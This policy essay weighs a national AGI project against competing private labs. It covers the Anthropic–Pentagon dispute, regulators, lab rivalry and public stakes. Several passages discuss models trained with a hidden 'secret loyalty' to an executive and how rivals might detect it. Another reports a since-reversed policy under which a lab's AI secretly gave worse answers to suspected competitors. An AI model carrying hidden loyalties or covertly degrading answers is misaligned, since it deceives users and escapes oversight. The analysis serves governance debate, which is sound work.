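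Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, considers a scenario in which the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it is effectively a world government. The project's chief executive might then collude with the board or ignore it. The note therefore favours a government-led project in this scenario, preferably one that several democracies share, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. It also favours a temporary arrangement that the members must renegotiate after some years, which would limit what a later president could inherit. But it considers a private company the least likely kind of project to gain such power, because its government could watch it and step in.

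### Rulers who never face an election

Advocates of public custody defend only elected governments, but authoritarian states show what might follow if an elected president used AGI to stay in power. Many dictators avoid naming an heir because, as the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in *Autocracy* (1987), an heir has a reason to remove them early. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that coups removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce would have far fewer generals and ministers to fear.

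Such a ruler would still die eventually, but that might not restore democracy. *When Dictators Die*, by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz (2016), looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived in 92% of cases.

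## Government and companies as checks on each other

Elections and handovers come years apart, so someone has to be able to notice and stop an abuse of AGI in between. An outside check is an actor who can do this and doesn't answer to those it checks. While AI labs are private, the government can be an outside check on them, and a lab can sometimes check the government by refusing to supply it. Critics of a national project say public ownership would end both checks.

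### Why an inspector should not own the plant

An inspector who finds a serious fault has to order an expensive repair or a shutdown. If the inspector's employer also owns the plant, the employer has to pay for it and admit a mistake. The employer can also overrule the inspector without anyone outside hearing about it. Inspection can fail this way without corruption if the people involved give their own side the benefit of the doubt.

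The United States tried this arrangement with nuclear power. A 1954 law gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and making sure the stations were safe. In 1964 and 1965, researchers at Brookhaven, one of the commission's laboratories, updated an estimate of the harm a severe reactor accident could do. They concluded that it might kill 45,000 people and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The commission worried about public support for nuclear power and didn't release the work until 1973, when critics threatened to sue for it.

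The commission had a similar conflict over the emergency system that floods a reactor with water if it loses its normal coolant. In small-scale tests in Idaho in late 1970, most of the emergency water escaped before it reached the simulated core. The commission adopted interim rules and kept licensing reactors. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of its own engineers and laboratory researchers testified that they doubted the rules were good enough.

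Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection, while research, promotion and the weapons plants went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The new regulator was willing to make unpopular decisions. In March 1979 it shut five reactors because of an error in calculating how their pipes would behave in an earthquake, and in 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. But a presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the regulator still had some of its predecessor's enthusiasm for promoting the industry.

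The weapons plants are a closer parallel to a national AGI project, because the government still owned them and the new regulator had no authority over them. The Department of Energy both set their production targets and policed their safety. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided one of these plants, Rocky Flats near Denver, where the contractor Rockwell made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged nobody at the Department of Energy.

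The raid complicates the critics' argument, since one part of the federal government did eventually investigate another. But the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency both answered to a president who had no personal reason to hide pollution in Colorado. Inspectors who work for the president would find it much harder to investigate the president's own abuses.

### What governments can do to a private lab

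Several state governments already regulate private labs without owning them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also tell state officials about catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally. This matters because the models most useful for a power grab may never go on sale. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

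The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and order it off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion.

On 30 September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The same month, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI called the suit unfair.

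Most of these checks would weaken or disappear if the federal government owned the lab.

| Outside check | What it can do to a private lab | What would change under federal ownership |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Require safety plans and incident reports, and seek fines | They would need Congress's permission to regulate the project |
| European Union | Test models, fine the company and order a model off the market | EU law exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
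| FTC | Demand documents, and sue over deceptive or unfair practices | It has no such power over other federal agencies |
| Senate committee | Subpoena executives and documents | The president could claim executive privilege |

A national AGI project could escape state regulation, a loss that is easy to overlook. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that Kentucky couldn't require federal sites, including Army bases, to get state air pollution permits. Congress changed the law the next year to allow this. It could similarly allow state inspection in the law creating a national AI project, but a president who wanted to keep the project secret would probably resist.

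### Weak regulators and captured ones

Advocates of a national project reply that these powers are weaker than they appear. California can fine a lab at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company as rich as Anthropic. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September isn't legally binding. Europe's rules took two years to become enforceable after its AI Act came into force, a long time when AI is improving so quickly.

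Companies also appear to influence the rules. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. New York's legislature wanted fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, but Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on cutting this to $3 million before she would sign. AI investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have put more than $100 million into a political fund that opposes strict state rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Officials also take jobs at AI companies. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategy, was recently deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary. These cases show how capture, in which a company steers the public body meant to oversee it, could happen, but they don't prove that it has.

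The critics are right that a legislature can strengthen a weak regulator, as Congress did in 1974. But their claim that an owner can't regulate itself goes too far, because Congress could also give a national project inspectors who answered to someone other than the president. It would have to build that system from nothing, though, while giving up most of the regulators that oversee the labs today.

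A regulator with the power to close a lab can also frighten it into obeying the president. Critics of a national project mention this risk of stronger regulation less often. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An FTC loyal to the president could investigate a lab for being dangerous or for being disobedient, and outsiders would have trouble telling which. State attorneys general are safer in this respect, since the president can't dismiss them.

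### Anthropic's two exceptions

The best test of whether a company can restrain the government is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these terms only through the contract. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, or alter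 or shut down a model the Pentagon had installed.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

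The two sides disagreed about whether the law was a sufficient limit. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the law had fallen behind. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

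He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that current AI wasn't reliable enough, and he offered to help improve it. He also said that without proper oversight, such weapons couldn't be relied on to show the judgement of professional troops. Colonel Cho's decision to stop reinforcements on their way to South Korea's parliament is an example of the judgement that would be missing.

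### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5pm on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Both threats were attempts at commandeering, which means directing a nominally private company by threat, contract, ownership stake or compulsory order.

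Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The Act lets the government require companies to give its orders priority, and anyone who wilfully refuses can face a year in prison. Presidents have also used it to collect information. In October 2023 Joe Biden used it to make AI labs report large training runs and the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

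The Act might not have worked against Anthropic. The Pentagon already had Claude, so it didn't need its order filled ahead of other customers'. It wanted different terms, and perhaps a differently trained model, and no court has decided whether the government can use the Act to demand a product that a company has chosen not to make. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Act's limits matter because a broad reading would give presidents some of that authority over AI.

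Hegseth never carried out this threat. Amodei publicly refused his demand on 26 February and said it made no sense to call Anthropic a security risk and Claude essential to national security at the same time. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3.47pm the next day, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave departments that depended on them up to six months to comply, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic at all. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also have military contracts, so Anthropic could have lost that computing power if both companies had obeyed him literally.

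### Two laws and two rulings

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation before Judge Lin in San Francisco and the other in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity supported the company in the appeals court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

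Judge Lin suspended the government's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond, and had misapplied a law about the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, because Anthropic wasn't an adversary. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, dated one business day after Hegseth announced his decision. Two days after writing it, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and said they were "very close". Lin did accept that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

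The appeals court was more deferential from the start. In April, with the country at war with Iran, it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The second law covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a defence system might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

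Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he noted that the Pentagon had kept giving Anthropic work for years while the company campaigned for limits on AI, and had acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term.

The rulings rest on different laws and reflect different worries. Anthropic can't alter a model the Pentagon has already installed, which undermined the government's original case, but it could still train the next one to refuse more requests. Lin thought the Pentagon could catch such a change because it and its cloud suppliers test every new model before use. Katsas gave more weight to the Pentagon's doubts.

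His reasoning could affect every frontier lab, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, a president may not need the Defense Production Act to pressure a lab.

Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

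For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies can still use it. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had almost finished replacing Claude on its classified systems. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, although RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) had reported that the company allowed it.

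### What the rival labs accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. By then, xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work, and Google reportedly signed a similar agreement in April.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo, for which he later apologised. The contract's limits at first went no further than existing law and policy, but in March, after public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. By July, OpenAI said its defence contracts did not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, Broadband Breakfast reports.

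If those limits have no exceptions, the Pentagon gave OpenAI roughly what it had refused to give Anthropic, which would suggest it objected more to Anthropic's defiance than to the terms. If they forbid only what the law already forbids, OpenAI conceded the main point in dispute.

### Restraining the state or dictating to it

Anthropic's supporters can say that it acted as critics of a national project hope private companies will, by refusing to help with mass surveillance and with replacing soldiers, two of the uses of AI that would most help a president seize power. It held out despite a threat of prosecution, and a court protected it from the harshest measures. The refusal also made the Pentagon's demand public, whereas an argument inside a classified project might have stayed secret.

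But nobody has shown that the refusal prevented any surveillance or stopped any weapon. The Pentagon denied wanting either, found other suppliers, and used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks failed.

The administration's supporters say an unelected company is trying to dictate defence policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the Pentagon can't make plans that depend on a supplier of critical AI that reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. He was also alarmed when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Amodei assured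 the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond its two exceptions.

The administration's supporters are right that a company's ability to shape military AI is dangerous in itself. The same kind of training that makes a model refuse to spy on citizens could make it secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. The Pentagon therefore needs to test what it buys, even when the supplier means well. An executive who wanted power could also present a refusal as a matter of conscience while bargaining for something else.

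Still, refusing to sell something is different from controlling it after the sale. Anthropic offered its terms, declined the Pentagon's, and left elected officials free to use someone else's AI. Its refusal justifies ending the contract, as Amodei accepted, but not forbidding other companies to trade with Anthropic. The charge that Anthropic was dictating policy would be much stronger if only one lab had AI good enough for the job, because that lab's refusal would then be a veto.

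Anthropic could also afford to refuse. It told the court that the bans might cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but it had many other customers, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion in November. A contractor that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income would probably have signed. If the government had owned Anthropic, Amodei could have resigned in protest, but Hegseth could have replaced him with someone who would remove the limits.

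## Several competing labs or one state monopoly

Competition made Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms less effective, because the government had other suppliers. But it also kept any one company or official from controlling all the best AI. If the labs were merged into one national project, whoever ran it would have that control.

### What merging the labs would change

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note updated in March 2025. They expect AI developers to work closely with the US government in either case, so they focus on the effects of having only one project.

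Merging the labs into one state project would remove the organisations best able to expose abuse. Staff at rival labs know how to train frontier models and have a commercial reason to point out flaws in a competitor's. If a single project employed them all, few people outside it would have the expertise to find a secret loyalty in its systems.

A state monopoly would weaken the incentive to sell access widely. A lab that keeps its best model to itself today risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A monopoly could hold back its best systems without that risk, which would give its leaders exclusive access to them.

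The third change is that a president could closely direct a single lab, but wouldn't have time to do the same with five. The project would also gain access to the government's other resources, and the two would become less independent of each other.

A law could reduce these dangers by making the project license its models to companies, or by banning it from political lobbying. But a government could repeal the law, whereas competing labs sell access because they need the business. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no plan that comes close to answering this.

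Some arguments favour merging the labs into one state project. Competing labs may neglect safety to get ahead, and a merger would end most of that pressure. Pooling America's computing power might also give it a longer lead over China, and therefore more time to pause before building superintelligence. But China could respond by merging its own labs or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically hard to stop. Regulation could slow a race between American labs without a merger, and competition sometimes encourages labs to publish safety research or examine one another's products.

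A single project would give thieves fewer systems to attack and could have the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought therefore thinks merging the labs would do more to protect models from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and motive to try harder.

Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Their guess also depends on their putting the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% and believed that a merger would slow the race could reasonably accept more risk of a coup.

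### How close the rivals are

A rival several years behind couldn't match a leading lab's AI and might not understand it well enough to expose its misuse. The research institute Epoch AI measures the gap between models with an index that combines more than 50 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had led it by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks.

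This overstates how often one company overtook another, because Epoch counts changes in the leading model, and OpenAI's new models often overtook its own older ones. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI led from August 2025 to June 2026 except for about three weeks, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Epoch also counts a change of leader however small the increase in score. In June, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had taken first place by one point, for the first time since 2024. In Epoch's own data on leads, OpenAI was still ahead by a fraction of a point.

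The contest became closer in the autumn. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place and that Google was closer than it had been since February. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 also took first place from Google on a separate index. By 17 November, OpenAI had moved into second place on that index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

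The leading labs also have different strengths. Lee found OpenAI's model ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's ahead in programming (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A lab planning to misuse its AI would therefore face at least two others with roughly comparable systems, unless its best unreleased model was far better than the ones it sold.

Anyone outside the labs can also download and run open-weight models. In the first five months of 2026, these trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or six on a stricter test, according to Epoch AI. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and labs don't always release their best models. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, Mantell and Stewart report. So even if every American lab merged or colluded, courts and journalists could probably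 still use AI about half a year behind the best closed models. But most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which might stop publishing them.

### When more labs means less risk

Each additional lab adds a rival that might expose a plot, but also a chief executive who might attempt one. Suppose every chief executive is equally likely to plot, and each rival has an independent chance *d* of exposing a plot in time. Compared with a single lab, the risk from *n* labs is then

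*n* × (1 − *d*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With five labs and a 50% chance that each rival exposes a plot, the risk is 0.31 times that of a single lab, so competition removes more than two-thirds of it. If the chance is only 10%, the risk is 3.3 times that of a single lab. Five labs are safer than one when the chance is above about a third.

The formula doesn't account for the president, or for the fact that a lab with no rivals would have more power, which is a separate reason to want several labs. Still, it suggests that competition protects people much better if rivals can learn about unreleased models. A lab can test anything a competitor sells, but a chief executive planning a coup would probably use a system that nobody outside the company had seen.

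### Rising costs and faster research

Rival labs may not stay close, partly because frontier AI is becoming more expensive. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, says that the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model is in the billions of dollars and that universities can hardly take part any more. Forethought replies that high costs should reduce the number of labs without necessarily leaving only one. If developing a model costs $20 billion and customers will spend a total of $50 billion, two labs can each take in $25 billion and make a profit, while three equal labs would each lose money. Two labs could still check each other, but they could collude much more easily than five.

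A bigger danger is that AI could speed up AI research in one lab before the others. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was the company's first public model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Fable 5.2's score was also above the recent trend, though Bogaart and colleagues warn that this is only one data point.

If eight points take four to six months, Fable 5.2's five-point lead was worth roughly three months. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months. At that pace, a lab three months ahead has AI that can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the second lab's AI can. This is a commercial advantage, but it probably wouldn't be enough to overpower a government.

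If the leading lab's AI makes its research ten times faster, and the second lab needs three more months to reach the same point, the leader will make thirty months of progress at today's pace in that time, while its rival makes three.

| Months since the leader sped up | Lead, in months of progress at today's pace | How much longer the leader's tasks can be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 12 | 8 times |
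| 2 | 21 | 38 times |
| 3 | 30 | About 180 times |

The second lab then speeds up too, so the gap stops growing, but it still equals two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The danger comes from one lab speeding up first, because if both had sped up on the same day, the original gap would have stayed the same size and the second lab could have covered it in about nine days.

The tenfold figure is invented and may be too high, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity double only every nine months. The second lab could also hire the leader's staff or learn from its products. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals complete copies of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. Either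 rule could help the second lab speed up sooner.

A merged national project would have no American lab competing with it. Its lead over the rest of the country could keep growing until the government shared the technology or someone abroad caught up. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI.

### Labs that cooperate and answer to one president

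Private labs can also agree not to compete with each other. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which can violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law.

Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging an illegal agreement that may have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said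 OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, but these remarks are weak evidence of a secret deal.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a joint slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks it sounds like an attempt to keep newcomers out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, who says legitimate cooperation on safety is already legal. The question was still being debated in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in mid-November.

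An agreement between labs to slow down could make a power grab less likely by stopping a three-month lead from turning into a 30-month one. But executives who plan releases together may become reluctant to accuse one another. The first step in Amodei's proposal avoids this problem by placing independent evaluators inside each lab. They would have access much like an employee's, so they could examine unreleased models without the companies coordinating.

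The labs' other common weakness is that they answer to the same government. Epoch AI finds that American companies developed every model that has led its index since 2023. One president can therefore threaten all the leading labs with lost contracts or a supply chain designation like Anthropic's. A president also needs only one of them to agree. If five labs each had an independent 50% chance of refusing an improper request, the chance that all five would refuse is

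0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

Competition is therefore a poor way to keep powerful AI from a president, but a better way to make sure that other people have it too. A lab that refused the president's request could still sell similar AI to Congress, state governments or the president's opponents, and its staff could tell the public what the president had asked for. A president who wanted exclusive access would have to take over or shut down every lab, which would be much harder to hide than a change of policy inside one project.

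### Would several private arsenals be safer?

Aschenbrenner objects that nobody would make nuclear weapons safer by giving several companies their own. He is right about nuclear weapons, because a second arsenal lets its owner threaten retaliation but can't shield a city from the first, and every new owner could start a war. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how much AI helps attackers compared with defenders.

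Recent tests on the Firefox browser show AI helping both attackers and defenders. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch's researchers found GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could attack six recent versions for about $1,000 each. Without human help, it built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that the developers had published but users hadn't yet received. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome. For defenders, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS.

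AI seems to make software flaws easier both to find and to exploit, so security depends heavily on how quickly fixes reach users. Defenders also benefit if they get the best models first. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, which gives them time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. But this restriction also gives OpenAI and those customers hacking abilities that others lack, which could help someone planning a coup.

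Attackers probably have a larger advantage with biological weapons, since they need only one dangerous pathogen while defenders have to protect everyone. Small drones may also favour surprise attacks, as Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases suggested. More owners of unrestricted AI would make both dangers worse, and Aschenbrenner's comparison fits these cases well.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works much less well for other parts of a power grab. Unlike a second nuclear arsenal, a second AI could check the first for secret loyalties, trace hidden payments or help an opposition party challenge an unlawful order in court. The comparison is therefore a reason to restrict who can use AI to make weapons, but not to give one organisation control of all AI's other uses.

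### Between open competition and a state monopoly

A state that buys AI from several labs gets some protection against each of them. If four companies supply the army's AI, a secret loyalty in one company's systems would affect only part of the force, and the army could use one supplier's models to inspect another's. Having several suppliers does less to restrain a president, who could move the most sensitive work to the most obedient one. A law could prevent that by capping each company's share of the military's AI.

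A private monopoly would have no rivals and an unelected leader. Regulators and police would still be outside the company, unlike under a state monopoly, but a president would have only one board to threaten or befriend. Konwinski gives an example of the power that even a company with rivals can claim. Anthropic adopted a policy under which its AI could give worse answers, without saying so, to people who seemed to be using it to train competing models. It reversed the policy after researchers complained. A monopolist would have less reason to listen to such complaints, because its critics could not switch to another supplier.

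Konwinski wants an open research commons, funded by public and charitable money, where independent scientists could work on frontier AI. He admits it couldn't match the largest labs' budgets. It could still employ experts who know enough to examine a lab's models and don't depend on any lab for their careers.

Forethought also suggests keeping a single project but restricting what it may do. The project would carry out pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of data. It would also test the models for safety. Then it would have to give several private companies access to models close to its best, which the companies would adapt for particular uses and compete to sell. The project itself could be public or private. American labs would no longer race to train the biggest model, customers would have a choice of suppliers, and the project couldn't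 use its AI to run other businesses.

But a loyalty hidden during pre-training might survive in every company's version, so customers who switched supplier could still be using AI with the same loyalty. The companies might find it, since several teams would be studying the same model, but none of them would have a model of its own to compare it with. The project would also have the newest AI before the companies did. If they received each model three months late while research ran ten times faster than today, they would be 30 months behind at today's pace. Any permitted delay would have to shrink as research sped up, and the people running the project would have a strong incentive to argue for a longer one.

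The reverse design would keep several labs but require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This could limit racing while leaving more than one organisation able to build frontier AI. But a president who controlled the body could use it to hold back any lab that disobeyed. The body's members would therefore need protection from dismissal, and a rejected lab would need a quick way to appeal in court.

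## Partnerships that join state and corporate power

Governments can also partner with private labs by buying shares in them, signing agreements with their chief executives or giving those executives public jobs. Supporters hope to combine the restraints on both sides, since officials answer to voters and courts, while companies have to worry about customers, shareholders and regulators. But a president and a chief executive who depend on each other could protect each other from those restraints.

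### Capture, commandeering and fusion

Capture gives a company control of its overseer, and commandeering gives the government control of the company, as the Pentagon attempted with Anthropic. Either way, someone usually has a reason to complain. When state and corporate power fuse, leaders on both sides gain from shielding each other, so neither side wants the public to find out.

The bribery scandal that brought down South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, involved a partnership between state and corporate power. In July 2015, Samsung's Lee Jae-yong needed shareholders to approve a merger that would tighten his hold on the company. The national pension fund voted for it, and a court later jailed Moon Hyung-pyo, the health minister at the time, for pressuring the fund. Samsung also paid millions of dollars to benefit a close friend of Park's. The arrangement suited both sides and collapsed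 only after journalists exposed the friend's influence in 2016.

A simple test for any partnership is whether each side can still refuse, expose or punish the other.

| Relation | What the company can still do | What the government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Refuse almost anything | Very little, because its officials rely on the company for advice, money or future jobs |
| Commandeering | Complain in public or sue, at great cost | Punish the company almost at will |
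| Fusion | Refuse or expose the government, but its leaders would suffer too | Punish or expose the company, but the president would suffer too |

Motives matter as much as legal powers here. The Justice Department can investigate a company, but it is unlikely to do so if the investigation would embarrass the president who appointed the department's leaders.

### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded the company but not yet paid. According to Intel's announcement, the government got no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it promised to vote with the directors on most matters. It also dropped conditions that might have let it reclaim $2.2 billion of earlier grants.

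The deal's terms make the government a passive investor and formally leave Intel as free to refuse it as before, but the negotiation looks a lot like commandeering. About two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan went to the White House, kept his job and agreed to the deal. Trump said afterwards that Tan had walked in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the country $10 billion. The government's promise to vote with the board also makes it harder for the government to punish Intel's directors by voting them out.

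Other deals give the president a direct say in company decisions. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the government received a golden share with a veto over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. While Trump is president, the veto belongs to him or someone he chooses. A similar share in a frontier lab could let a president block the release of a model or the appointment of a chief executive.

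The government has also taken a cut of chip export revenue. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) treats this as part of a nationalisation that has already begun. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. Officials are supposed to refuse a licence if the sale would endanger national security, but under this agreement the government earns money only when they approve one.

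### Public shares in the labs

Kalash says OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, presented as a way for citizens to share in the gains from AI. The company has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund for citizens, including those who own no shares. The Free Press Journal's *Trump Claims Credit For Jensen Huang’s Nvidia Return* reports that Trump sounded enthusiastic in November 2026 when CNBC asked him about a government stake in Nvidia. It also reports that he raised concerns about litigation and insider trading and announced no plan. The insider trading concern is reasonable, since a government that regulates a company knows in advance about decisions that will move its share price. Bernie Sanders would go much further and have the public own half of the large AI companies.

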